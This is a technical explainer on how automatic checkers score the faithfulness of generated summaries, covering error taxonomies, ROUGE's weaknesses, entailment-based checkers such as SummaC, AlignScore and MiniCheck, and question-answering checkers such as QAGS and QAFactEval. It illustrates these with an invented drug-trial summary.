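# Evaluating the faithfulness of generated summaries: what coarse consistency scores miss

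## What a faithfulness check has to decide

Automatic summarisation uses software to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one, called the source, such as a news article, a meeting transcript or a report of a clinical trial. Older systems mostly copied sentences from the source, which kept summaries accurate but often made them read badly. Large language models write new sentences, which can be fluent but wrong. A summary is faithful when the source supports everything in it. A checker is any automatic method that scores or labels a summary's faithfulness to its source. Some checkers use an entailment model (a model trained to detect whether one text supports another), some generate questions and compare answers, some split the summary into short claims, and some prompt a general language model to rate the summary.

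Summaries from better models still need checking. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a five-point scale, human raters scored the human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but they found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. Readers therefore cannot infer faithfulness from how well a summary reads.

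Many checkers return a coarse score, which is a single number or label for a whole sentence or text. It doesn't show what is wrong or where. Such a score can hide faults like those in the invented example below, which later sections also use.

**Source**

- (S1) The trial enrolled 412 adults with type 2 diabetes at 14 clinics.
- (S2) After 12 months, average weight had fallen by 4.8 kg with the drug and 1.1 kg with placebo.
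- (S3) Among patients under 65 the drug may also reduce hospital admissions, though the difference was not statistically significant.
- (S4) Nausea was reported by 31% of treated patients.
- (S5) The manufacturer paid for the study.

**Summary**

- (A) The trial enrolled 412 adults with type 2 diabetes.
- (B) Those on the drug lost 8.4 kg on average.
- (C) The drug reduces hospital admissions.
- (D) Nausea affected 31% of treated patients.
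- (E) The manufacturer funded the study.

Sentences A, D and E are faithful. B swaps two digits, which overstates the weight loss by 75%. C omits the hedge "may", the restriction to patients under 65 and the caveat that the difference was not statistically significant, so a tentative finding about some patients becomes a flat claim about all of them. With three of the five sentences faithful, the average score is 0.6. A reader who sees only that average cannot tell that the weight loss figure is wrong or that the claim about hospital admissions has almost no support.

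### Support and truth

Faithfulness and factuality are different properties. A statement is factual when it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. If the trial had really enrolled 421 adults and S1 had a typing error, sentence A would be faithful but false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of the opposite case. The journalist's one-sentence summary of a BBC article about the contest for London mayor gave the election year as 2016, which is correct, but nothing in the article supports it.

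The literature does not use "faithfulness" and "factuality" consistently. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) use the word "factuality" but take the article as the ground truth, so they measure faithfulness. Others use "factual consistency", which Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, define as support from the source for every piece of information in the output. "Hallucination" can mean either an unsupported statement or a false one. Readers therefore have to check what a summary was compared with, because they cannot tell from the name of the score.

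The workable test for an omission is whether the source supports what is left in the summary. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of evaluation methods (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), describes a faithful summary as one that neither adds to, omits from nor contradicts its source, but no summary could meet that description literally, because all summaries leave things out. The summary of the trial drops the 14 clinics and the placebo result, and neither omission makes any remaining sentence unsupported. Dropping "may" from C does, because C then makes a stronger claim than S3. Language models have trouble applying this test. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that they tended to flag missing details as errors even when instructed to examine only the facts present in the summary.

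### Contradictions and additions

Unfaithful statements divide roughly into those that misstate something in the source and those that add something it does not contain. Maynez and colleagues call the first kind intrinsic hallucinations and the second kind extrinsic. They had three annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries that four systems and the journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained an addition, while 17% to 20% contained a misstatement. Additions appeared in 73% of the journalists' summaries, a higher share than for any of the systems.

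Those systems are old, and their training summaries were full of outside information. But additions still dominate in some recent work. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which covers summaries of whole books, additions made up 95% of faithfulness errors and misstatements 5%. A checker could do well on such a collection even if it were poor at catching a wrong number.

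Whether a true addition should count as a fault depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues would accept correct background knowledge, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous. Liu and colleagues argue that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who add context on purpose more often than models do. In their test on science news, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models when the source was the only evidence, but their scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside knowledge. The instructions for the other four datasets forbade outside information, so checking against the source alone suits them. It would also suit a summary of a drug trial, because the reader needs to know what that trial found.

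Even once the rule is set, true additions are hard to catch. The language models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested often accepted correct information that was missing from the source, apparently because it matched what they had learned in training.

Sentence B plainly contradicts S2. C is harder to classify because S3 leaves open whether the drug reduces admissions. Maynez and colleagues would probably call C intrinsic, since it misrepresents material from the source, but Lamsiyah and colleagues use that word only for contradictions, and C doesn't directly contradict anything in the source. A checker that looks only for contradictions could pass it.

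### Types of error, and where numbers and hedges fall

Pagnoni and colleagues proposed a finer classification, usually known by the name of their dataset, FRANK. They built it on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that breaks a statement into an event or relation (the predicate), its main participants, and circumstances such as time and place. Their examples are based on a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019 after an outbreak in 2014.

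| FRANK type | What is wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The regulator "rejected" the vaccine |
| Entity | A main participant, or an attribute of one | A COVID-19 vaccine in place of the Ebola vaccine |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner, direction or modality | Approval in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They" with nobody for it to refer to |
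| Discourse link | The order or causal connection between statements | Human trials before the sequencing of the virus |
| Out-of-source | Content that the source does not contain | Clinical trials in China |

A seventh type covers grammar so broken that a sentence loses its meaning. Annotators applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries from systems of the time and found at least one error in 60% of them. Entity errors were the most common type, at 36%, followed by out-of-source errors at 27% and circumstance errors at 13%.

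None of the types is specifically for numbers. A wrong year is a circumstance error, but a wrong count could be a wrong attribute of a participant, and so an entity error. A figure with no counterpart in the source is an out-of-source error in FRANK. Later work that borrows or adapts such schemes classifies wrong numbers in different ways. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), which extends the FRANK types, swaps the numbers of students and teachers killed in a shooting and labels the result a circumstance error. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) counts wrong numbers as entity errors. The 8.4 in sentence B could thus be an entity error in one dataset and a circumstance error in another.

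Qualifiers, the words that limit a claim, are spread across even more error categories. FRANK lists modality among the circumstances, so the lost "may" in C would be a circumstance error. Bai and colleagues classify the same kind of fault as a predicate error. In their example, a forecast that cinema takings in 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a statement that they did. They use the label entity error when they shorten "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which removes a limit on scope much as C removes "under 65". The lost caveat about statistical significance has no obvious place in any of these schemes.

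*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an evaluator of such details needs. Its error types for summaries of interviews and council meetings include one for tense and modality. In one example, a ruling that could allow students to graduate becomes one that has allowed it. There are also separate types for opinions stated as facts, where the lost qualifier is an attribution, and for errors of reasoning. In a reasoning example, the summary gives 300,000 planned job cuts at three carmakers, where the source has 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000. The correct total, 100,000, is not in the source, so a checker that only looked for a matching number would not find it.

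Broad error types create two problems. An entity-error rate of 36% doesn't show how many of the errors were wrong names and how many were wrong quantities. People also disagree about the labels. The FRANK annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect), and 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three had marked as wrong. They often confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-source errors.

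Models have the same difficulty. Bai and colleagues planted errors in correct summaries and asked language models to name the type. Given one example, GPT-4o correctly labelled 85% of predicate errors, 62% of entity errors and 45% of circumstance errors. When the researchers merged the three types into one category, its accuracy was 90%. Much of its apparent weakness on circumstance errors therefore came from confusing similar labels rather than failing to notice an error. For numbers and hedges, it seems better to record the fault directly, as "wrong quantity" or "hedge dropped", and map it onto a published scheme only when a comparison requires it.

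### Why word overlap does not settle the matter

Traditional scores for summaries count shared words. ROUGE, the most common family, compares a summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person, and does not use the source. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) points out that such scores penalize paraphrase and cannot detect factual inconsistencies. They are still popular for evaluating faithfulness, according to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025).

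Sentence B can get a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though its figure is wrong. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, and TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* documents the same default. The figure 8.4 becomes the two tokens "8" and "4", and 4.8 becomes "4" and "8". ROUGE-1 ignores order, so B scores 1.0 against the reference "Those on the drug lost 4.8 kg on average." It scores 0.67 on ROUGE-2 and 0.90 on ROUGE-L. A faithful paraphrase, "Treated patients weighed an average of 4.8 kg less after a year", gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.35.

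Larger samples show a similar pattern. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for an entailment model. After controlling for differences between systems and datasets, Pagnoni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 for ROUGE-1. In their breakdown by error type, ROUGE-L did best on unverifiable content and correlated negatively with errors in predicates, entities and circumstances, the categories that cover most wrong numbers and lost hedges.

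### Measuring a checker

An evaluator measures how good a checker is by running it on items people have labelled and counting the four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 summary sentences contain an error.

| | Contains an error | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Checker passes it | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 14/20 = 0.70.
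- The false alarm rate is the share of faithful items that it wrongly flags: 8/80 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 14/22 = 0.64.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of faithful items passed: (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80.

Plain accuracy here is 86%, but a checker that passed every sentence would reach 80%, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark that combines six datasets, adopted balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries ranged from about 6% in one dataset to 91% in another. Balanced accuracy needs a yes-or-no answer, so a checker that outputs a number also needs a threshold, and *SummaC* allowed a different one for each dataset. A user without labelled data of the same kind can't choose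 a threshold this way.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 20 of 1,000 sentences contained errors, the same checker, with recall and false alarm rate unchanged, would flag 14 real errors and 98 faithful sentences. Precision would drop from 0.64 to 0.125, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.80.

Which class counts as "positive" also matters. The definitions above treat an error as positive. *SummaC* treats a consistent summary as positive, and under that convention the F1 in the table would be 0.91 instead of 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the same either way.

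A check with high recall can also raise many false alarms. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of question answering, three people judged 200 answers from a language model. Two automatic methods, ROUGE-L with a commonly used threshold and a language-model judge, each caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. But only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 73.6% of those the judge flagged. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

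All of these measures pool different kinds of error. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors in the table are complete fabrications and eight are wrong numbers or dropped hedges, and the checker catches all the fabrications but only two of the others. Overall recall is still 0.70, but recall on the wrong numbers and dropped hedges is 0.25. With eight such errors, catching one more would raise that figure by 12.5 percentage points, so the test needs many more of them to measure recall on detail errors reliably.

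## Scoring sentences by entailment

Entailment models come from an older research task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). It can check faithfulness by taking the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Most of the small, low-compute checkers of the past seven years work this way. They differ mainly in how they split the two texts and in their training data.

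The model produces one raw number for each label. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. In the drug trial example, suppose the premise is S3 ("may also reduce hospital admissions" among patients under 65) and the hypothesis is C ("The drug reduces hospital admissions"). If the raw numbers were 2.0 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction, the probabilities would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The model would wrongly choose entailment over neutral, though not very confidently.

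Many checkers keep only the entailment probability, since neutral is as much a failure as contradiction. *SummaC* tested this on its benchmark with its default model and found a balanced accuracy of 74.4% for entailment alone and 72.5% for contradiction alone. No combination of labels did better than entailment alone.

### FactCC and rule-made errors

Off-the-shelf entailment models did badly at first. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. They then tested it on 503 labelled summary sentences, where its class-balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The MNLI pairs are short, whereas a summary sentence has to be compared with a whole article.

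FactCC is a checker trained on correct and incorrect sentences generated by a program. The program picks a sentence from a news article and keeps it as a correct example, sometimes after translating it into another language and back to get a paraphrase. To make an incorrect example, it negates a verb, swaps a pronoun, or replaces a name or number with another from the same article, such as changing a $12.6 million lien to $3.45 million. The program also duplicates or drops random words so that the model learns to handle clumsy text. BERT then takes the full article and one sentence as input and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. This brought accuracy on the 503 sentences to 74.2%.

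FactCC's rules copy the errors the researchers saw most often in summaries at the time, which were wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Sentence B resembles a number swap, but FactCC always takes its replacement numbers from the source, and the 8.4 kg in B appears nowhere in it. No rule produces an error like the one in C, because none removes a hedge or a restriction.

Models trained on rule-generated errors also transfer poorly to other data. *SummaC* later tested FactCC on six datasets, and FactCC scored 75.9% on its own test data but 57.6% and 59.4% on two others. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, found a similar drop in a model they trained on randomly swapped words. The model was right 98.5% of the time on further examples of swapped words, but 29.6% on sentences where correct synonyms had replaced the original words.

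### One verdict per grammatical relation

Goyal and Durrett wanted a method that identifies the faulty words in a sentence. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, and each link is called an arc. In sentence B, one arc connects "lost" to "kg" and another connects "kg" to "8.4". For each arc, their model, DAE (dependency arc entailment), combines its internal representations of the two words with the type of link and outputs the probability that the source supports that relation. The sentence score is the mean of these probabilities.

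Nobody had labelled arcs at scale, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from paraphrases. They assumed the source supports every arc in a good paraphrase. For bad examples, they took the lowest-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model and marked an arc as unsupported if it did not appear in the input, the good paraphrase, or the model's top-ranked output. These labels agreed with hand labels 82% of the time.

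The main summarisation test of DAE had 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. DAE scored the correct one higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the same base model trained on MNLI and 83.9% for people. The gain in accuracy is small, and the main benefit is that a low arc score shows where the problem is.

Averaging the arc scores loses much of that benefit. If a parser found eight arcs in B, and seven scored 0.95 while the arc from "kg" to "8.4" scored 0.05, the sentence would still get 0.84. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if even one arc is unsupported, but they used the mean because they found that taking the minimum was very unstable.

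Sentence C is harder still. Its arcs link "drug" to "reduces", "reduces" to "admissions" and "admissions" to "hospital", and S3 contains all of those relations. Because "may" is missing from the sentence, it has no arc to score. Goyal and Durrett list a related limitation, which is that arcs do not mark negation or quantification, so the model can detect these only from the surrounding words.

### SummaC: a matrix of sentence pairs

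*SummaC* attributed the early failures of entailment models to a mismatch in length. In its opening example, a model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary assigns the summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document does not support the third sentence. When the model compares one source sentence with one summary sentence at a time, the third sentence never scores above 0.04.

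The method runs the model on every such pair. With M source sentences and N summary sentences this gives an M × N matrix, in which E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. The zero-shot version, which needs no further training, computes

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

For each summary sentence, it keeps the score of the best-matching source sentence, then averages these scores over the summary. In the illustration, the three maximum scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary's score is 0.67.

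Here is the same calculation for the drug trial, with invented probabilities.

| Summary sentence | Best source sentence | Entailment probability | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (412 adults) | S1 | 0.97 | Yes |
| B (8.4 kg) | S2 | 0.62 | No |
| C (hospital admissions) | S3 | 0.71 | No |
| D (nausea) | S4 | 0.98 | Yes |
| E (funding) | S5 | 0.96 | Yes |

The mean is 0.848. The summary and every sentence in it pass at a cut-off of 0.5. Without B and C the mean would be 0.97, so these two serious errors lower it by 0.12. B and C have the lowest scores, and a cut-off of 0.8 would catch both, but the evaluator would need labelled data to choose that cut-off.

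The second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a score based on all the probabilities in a summary sentence's column of the matrix, because a single high value may be a fluke of the entailment model. It sorts the probabilities into 50 equal bins from 0 to 1, counts those in each bin, and combines the counts using learned weights. It then averages the sentence scores as before. Training used only 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples. On the *SummaC* benchmark, Conv scored 74.4% and the zero-shot version 72.1%, while the best checker of another kind, which generated and answered questions, scored 69.4%. With Conv, however, a user can no longer trace a low score to one failed match.

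*MiniCheck* (2024) tested both versions on newer data, where Conv's lead over the zero-shot version depended on the cut-off. With one fixed cut-off for all datasets, Conv scored 62.1% and the zero-shot version 67.9%. With a cut-off tuned for each dataset, Conv was slightly ahead, at 71.3% to 70.4%. A published SummaC-Conv result may therefore be a poor guide to how the checker will do on a new kind of text.

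### When the support is spread over several sentences

Taking the maximum over source sentences assumes that a single one contains all the support for a summary sentence. Suppose the summary had included the sentence "The manufacturer paid for a trial with 412 participants." This is faithful, since S5 supports the payment and S1 supports the number, but neither entails the whole sentence. Both probabilities may therefore be low, and the checker may wrongly flag it. Pronouns cause the same problem when the name they refer to is in an earlier source sentence.

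The obvious remedy is a longer premise. *SummaC* tried blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, which raised Conv from 74.4% to 74.7%. Such blocks would not help here, since S1 and S5 are not neighbours. *MiniCheck* ran the zero-shot version on its own benchmark, where most items need evidence from several sentences, and got better results with whole paragraphs than with single sentences.

Some models become less accurate again when the premise is longer. A model trained only on MNLI had a zero-shot accuracy of 57.4% on the *SummaC* benchmark with the whole document as premise and 70.3% with single sentences. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, scored 73.1% and 72.1%. Long premises seem to reduce accuracy mostly when the training pairs were short or unsuitable.

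Searching a long source can let more unsupported statements through, because each extra passage is another chance for one to score highly. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, measured this on telephone conversations, using a small entailment model and chunks of five lines. When they gave the model the passage that annotators had selected, it correctly rejected 63.6% of unsupported statements. When it searched the full conversation and kept the best chunk, it rejected only 39.7%, while its accuracy on supported statements rose from 88.4% to 92.2%. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.98 brought the rejection rate back up to 61.4%. Some of the labels are doubtful (annotators agreed unanimously on only about half of the statements originally collected), but a drop of 24 points is hard to explain by that alone.

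Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a more selective method from 2024, INFUSE, which adds source context step by step for each summary sentence, with the aim of using only as much as needed.

### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) combines scores as SummaC does, but it divides the text differently and uses a differently trained model. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the method. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores across the summary. The whole drug trial source fits into one chunk, so the model would process S1 and S5 together.

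The score itself is the probability that the two texts are "aligned", a broader notion than entailment. AlignScore learned it from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven tasks, among them question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification. Much of this material was noisy. Wang and colleagues cleaned it, kept about a tenth, switched to a different base model, and raised the average AUC over four benchmarks from 79.6 to 82.3. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random faithful item scores higher than a random unfaithful one, so it needs no cut-off.)

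MiniCheck goes further in checking sentences that involve several facts. According to one interview summary, some airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. The source supports three of the sentence's four small facts, and a reader has to combine several turns of the conversation to find the unsupported one.

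*MiniCheck* produced training data of this kind in two ways. The first starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence missing. If the remaining material no longer supports the fact, this becomes an unsupported example.

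The second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises part of an article in one sentence, and the procedure then deletes the article's sentences one at a time and rechecks each fact. Both methods pair the same claim with documents that support it and documents that don't, so a model cannot learn the answer from the claim alone.

This gave 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of entailment pairs chosen because earlier models had misclassified them. In a check of 80 examples, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Even so, adding the new examples raised the average balanced accuracy of the best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, from 59.9% to 74.7% over ten datasets. GPT-4 reached 75.3% on the same datasets, but running it on the 13,000 test items cost $107, compared with $0.24 for MiniCheck.

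### Why sentences B and C can score well

If anything, the invented scores of 0.62 and 0.71 make the checkers look better than they are. *MiniCheck* found that most of them return values near 0 or 1. In an example from Wang and colleagues, AlignScore still gave a sentence 0.965 after they misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze". Three plausible reasons could explain why a sentence with a detail error gets a high score, though some have better evidence than others.

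The first is word overlap. Every content word of C is in S3 in some form, and B shares "drug", "average" and "kg" with S2. Goyal and Durrett show summaries in which an MNLI model gave high scores to text that used the right words but related them wrongly, and they attribute this to a bias towards overlap. Their examples don't isolate the cause, though. Overlap also can't fully explain the scores, since AlignScore dropped from 0.98 to 0.02 when Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft".

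Giving a whole sentence one label may also cause missed errors, because the correct parts may outweigh the wrong one. *MiniCheck* tested this by splitting sentences into facts and requiring support for each. The average score rose by 1.2 points for zero-shot SummaC, 1.1 for AlignScore and 0.3 for GPT-4, but fell by 1.4 for the best MiniCheck model. If the single label were the main problem, splitting should have helped more. Splitting would also help little with B and C, because each is already close to a single fact.

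With equal amounts of training data derived from MNLI, Goyal and Durrett's model scored 78.5% on the summary ranking test when trained on arc labels and 68.8% when trained on sentence labels. This seems to differ from *MiniCheck*'s result, but *MiniCheck* split sentences only at test time, whereas Goyal and Durrett changed the training labels. A finer breakdown may well help more in training than at test time. The comparison between label types is imperfect, since the arc model also saw machine-made paraphrases with errors, which the sentence model did not.

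The best-tested explanation is that training pairs contain too few contrasts in numbers. Wang and colleagues added pairs in which only a name or a number had changed, and AUC on held-out number changes rose from 88.0 to 91.8. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found a much larger effect with Qwen3-8B, a small general language model, on true claims made false by altering a value. The model recognised 62.8% of these claims as false without extra training, 8.65% after training on unaltered claims only, and 97.7% after training that included altered claims. Training on unaltered claims alone had taught it to ignore the number. Some alterations were artificial, such as replacing digits with "#" signs, but the pattern was the same when a random number replaced the original. Both experiments used test items made in the same way as the training items, so they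 may overstate the gain on errors that summarisers actually make.

For C, the matching explanation is that training pairs rarely differ only in certainty or scope. This is still conjecture, but it fits what is in the training data. FactCC's rules don't change hedges, and MiniCheck's unsupported examples come from deleting evidence, not from strengthening the wording of the claim. Wang and colleagues' instructions for changing numbers include turning "at least one" into "at most one", which changes a qualifier, but nothing like removing "may". Testing the explanation would require training a model with and without hedge contrasts and comparing the two, which none of these papers does.

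### Scores then and now

The original results are useful as history, but scores on the two main benchmarks are not comparable. The *SummaC* benchmark covers news summaries by older systems. LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced, consists mostly of text written by language models, including answers to questions. It also fixes the cut-off at the midpoint of each checker's scale.

| Checker | Premise | *SummaC* benchmark, 2021 (%) | LLM-AggreFact, 2024 (%) |
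|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Whole article | 62.8 | – |
| DAE | Whole source | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| SummaC zero-shot | Sentence (paragraph in 2024) | 72.1 | 67.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence | 74.4 | 62.1 |
| AlignScore | Chunk of about 350 tokens | – | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck, 770M | Document | – | 74.7 |

By November 2026 larger models had overtaken all of them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact, which now has an eleventh dataset. The top five places belong to "decision models", which companies began to release in 2026. Like entailment models, they answer a closed question with probabilities instead of writing text, but they are much bigger. The highest published average was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion parameters. On the ten datasets that *MiniCheck* also used, its average works out at 78.35%, 3.65 points above MiniCheck and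 about 8 above AlignScore.

The progress is uneven across datasets. On claims from Wikipedia and the pages they cite, nimble-v4-max scores 87.1% and MiniCheck 72.2%. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, they score 60.4% and 59.0%, not much better than guessing. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the task closest to the one FactCC was built for, the older MiniCheck model still leads, with 69.9% to 67.6%. That lead may be due to chance, since only about 56 of the 558 summaries contain an error and each additional error caught raises the score by 0.9 points.

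Hobbs and Hinson's system combines three models and scored 76.5% on those news summaries and 79.5% overall, which is statistically level with nimble-v4-max. They also report that two commercial decision models, each used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The benchmark labels claims only as supported or not, so it gives no separate recall for wrong numbers or lost hedges.

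Small entailment models remain in use because they need little compute and anyone can run them. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes one that matches each claim with the most similar passage, takes the entailment probability, and subtracts the mean from 1 to get a hallucination score. That formula gives 0.152 for the five sentence scores above, which makes the wrong weight loss and the missing "may" no easier to see. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses MiniCheck as a baseline on news summaries, where it beat the paper's own untrained detector by 72.1% to 57.4%. MiniCheck is a reasonable baseline for news summaries. SummaC is a riskier choice outside news. Sung and colleagues found that Conv's scores for summaries of Spanish conversations differed by 40 to 60 points from those for Arabic,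 Mandarin and Russian, and that the scores did not fall consistently when transcription and translation errors degraded the summaries.

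## Scoring by questions and answers

If a summary is faithful, a question about its content should get the same answer from the summary as from the source. Question-based checkers score summaries on this basis. Two of the best known date from 2020, when entailment models still did badly on whole articles. They appealed partly because a reader could see from a mismatched answer which words were wrong. The usual procedure has six steps.

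1. A program picks answer phrases from the summary, usually names and noun phrases.
2. A question-generation model writes a question for each phrase, using the summary as context.
3. An answering model tries each question on the summary. The checker discards questions that the model cannot answer or answers with a different phrase.
4. The answering model answers the remaining questions from the source, or returns "unanswerable".
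5. The checker compares each answer from the source with the phrase from the summary and scores the match from 0 to 1.
6. It averages these scores over all the questions.

Most early versions compared answers by token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over words. Precision is the share of words in one answer that also occur in the other, and recall is the same share with the answers swapped. In the drug trial example, the phrase from sentence B is "8.4 kg" and the source gives "4.8 kg". One of the two tokens matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The wrong number gets half credit because the unit is right. If the phrases were "8.4 kg on average" and "4.8 kg on average", the score would be 0.75.

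| Sentence | Phrase from the summary | Question | Answer from the source | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8.4 kg | How much did those on the drug lose on average? | 4.8 kg | 0.5 |
| B | the drug | What were those who lost 8.4 kg on average taking? | the drug | 1 |
| C | hospital admissions | What does the drug reduce? | hospital admissions | 1 |
| C | the drug | What reduces hospital admissions? | the drug | 1 |

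Sentence C gets a perfect score. Neither question covers how certain the effect is or for whom it holds, so the checker doesn't detect the missing "may" and "under 65". If the checker picks seven more phrases from the three faithful sentences and all of them match, the whole summary scores 10.5/11, or 0.95.

### How the main checkers differ

Four checkers account for most of this literature. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) published a very similar method, FEQA, at about the same time. The other two are QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) and QAFactEval (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

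| Checker | Answer phrases | Training data for the question writer | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Names and noun phrases, ten per summary | Questions about CNN articles | Token F1 |
| FEQA | Names and noun phrases | Statements rewritten as questions | Token F1 |
| QuestEval | Names and nouns, from both summary and source | Questions about Wikipedia and CNN articles | Token F1 for questions from the summary, answerability for questions from the source |
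| QAFactEval | Noun phrases | Statements rewritten as questions | Learned score, set to 0 if the source cannot answer |

QAGS generates up to 100 candidate questions per summary and keeps the 20 most probable. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. Using fewer questions to save computing time therefore makes the score less reliable, and also makes it more likely that the questions will miss a single wrong figure.

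QuestEval adds a second set of questions, generated from the source and answered from the summary, to measure coverage, or how much of the important content the summary includes. For these questions, QuestEval checks only whether the summary can answer them, because token F1 would give "ACL" a score of 0 against "Association for Computational Linguistics". Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer then counts as much as a right one. The final score is the harmonic mean of the scores from the two sets of questions.

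The coverage half of QuestEval makes it a worse measure of faithfulness. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, using only the questions written from the summary gave a correlation of 0.465 with the consistency ratings, while the full score gave 0.420. Interpreting a published QuestEval score therefore requires knowing whether it includes the coverage half.

### Which components mattered

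Fabbri and colleagues changed one component of QAFactEval at a time and measured balanced accuracy on validation data from the *SummaC* benchmark.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 77.5 |
| Named entities only as answer phrases | 66.4 |
| Longest possible noun phrases | 75.7 |
| Weakest question writer | 67.0 |
| Weakest answering model | 75.7 |
| Exact match between answers | 68.4 |
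| Token F1 between answers | 71.7 |
| Only whether the source can answer | 73.3 |
| Older learned comparison | 71.8 |
| No filtering of questions and no penalty for unanswerable ones | 67.4 |

Choosing named entities worked badly because there were only about three per summary, while the other ways of choosing phrases gave more than ten. The best question-generation model produced long questions, about 17 tokens against 10 for the others, and copied most of the words from the summary. The choice of answering model made little difference. Checking only whether the source could answer a question worked better than comparing the words of the answers with token F1, which suggests that token F1 was a poor measure. The test items were a fifth of the validation data, so differences of a point or two mean little.

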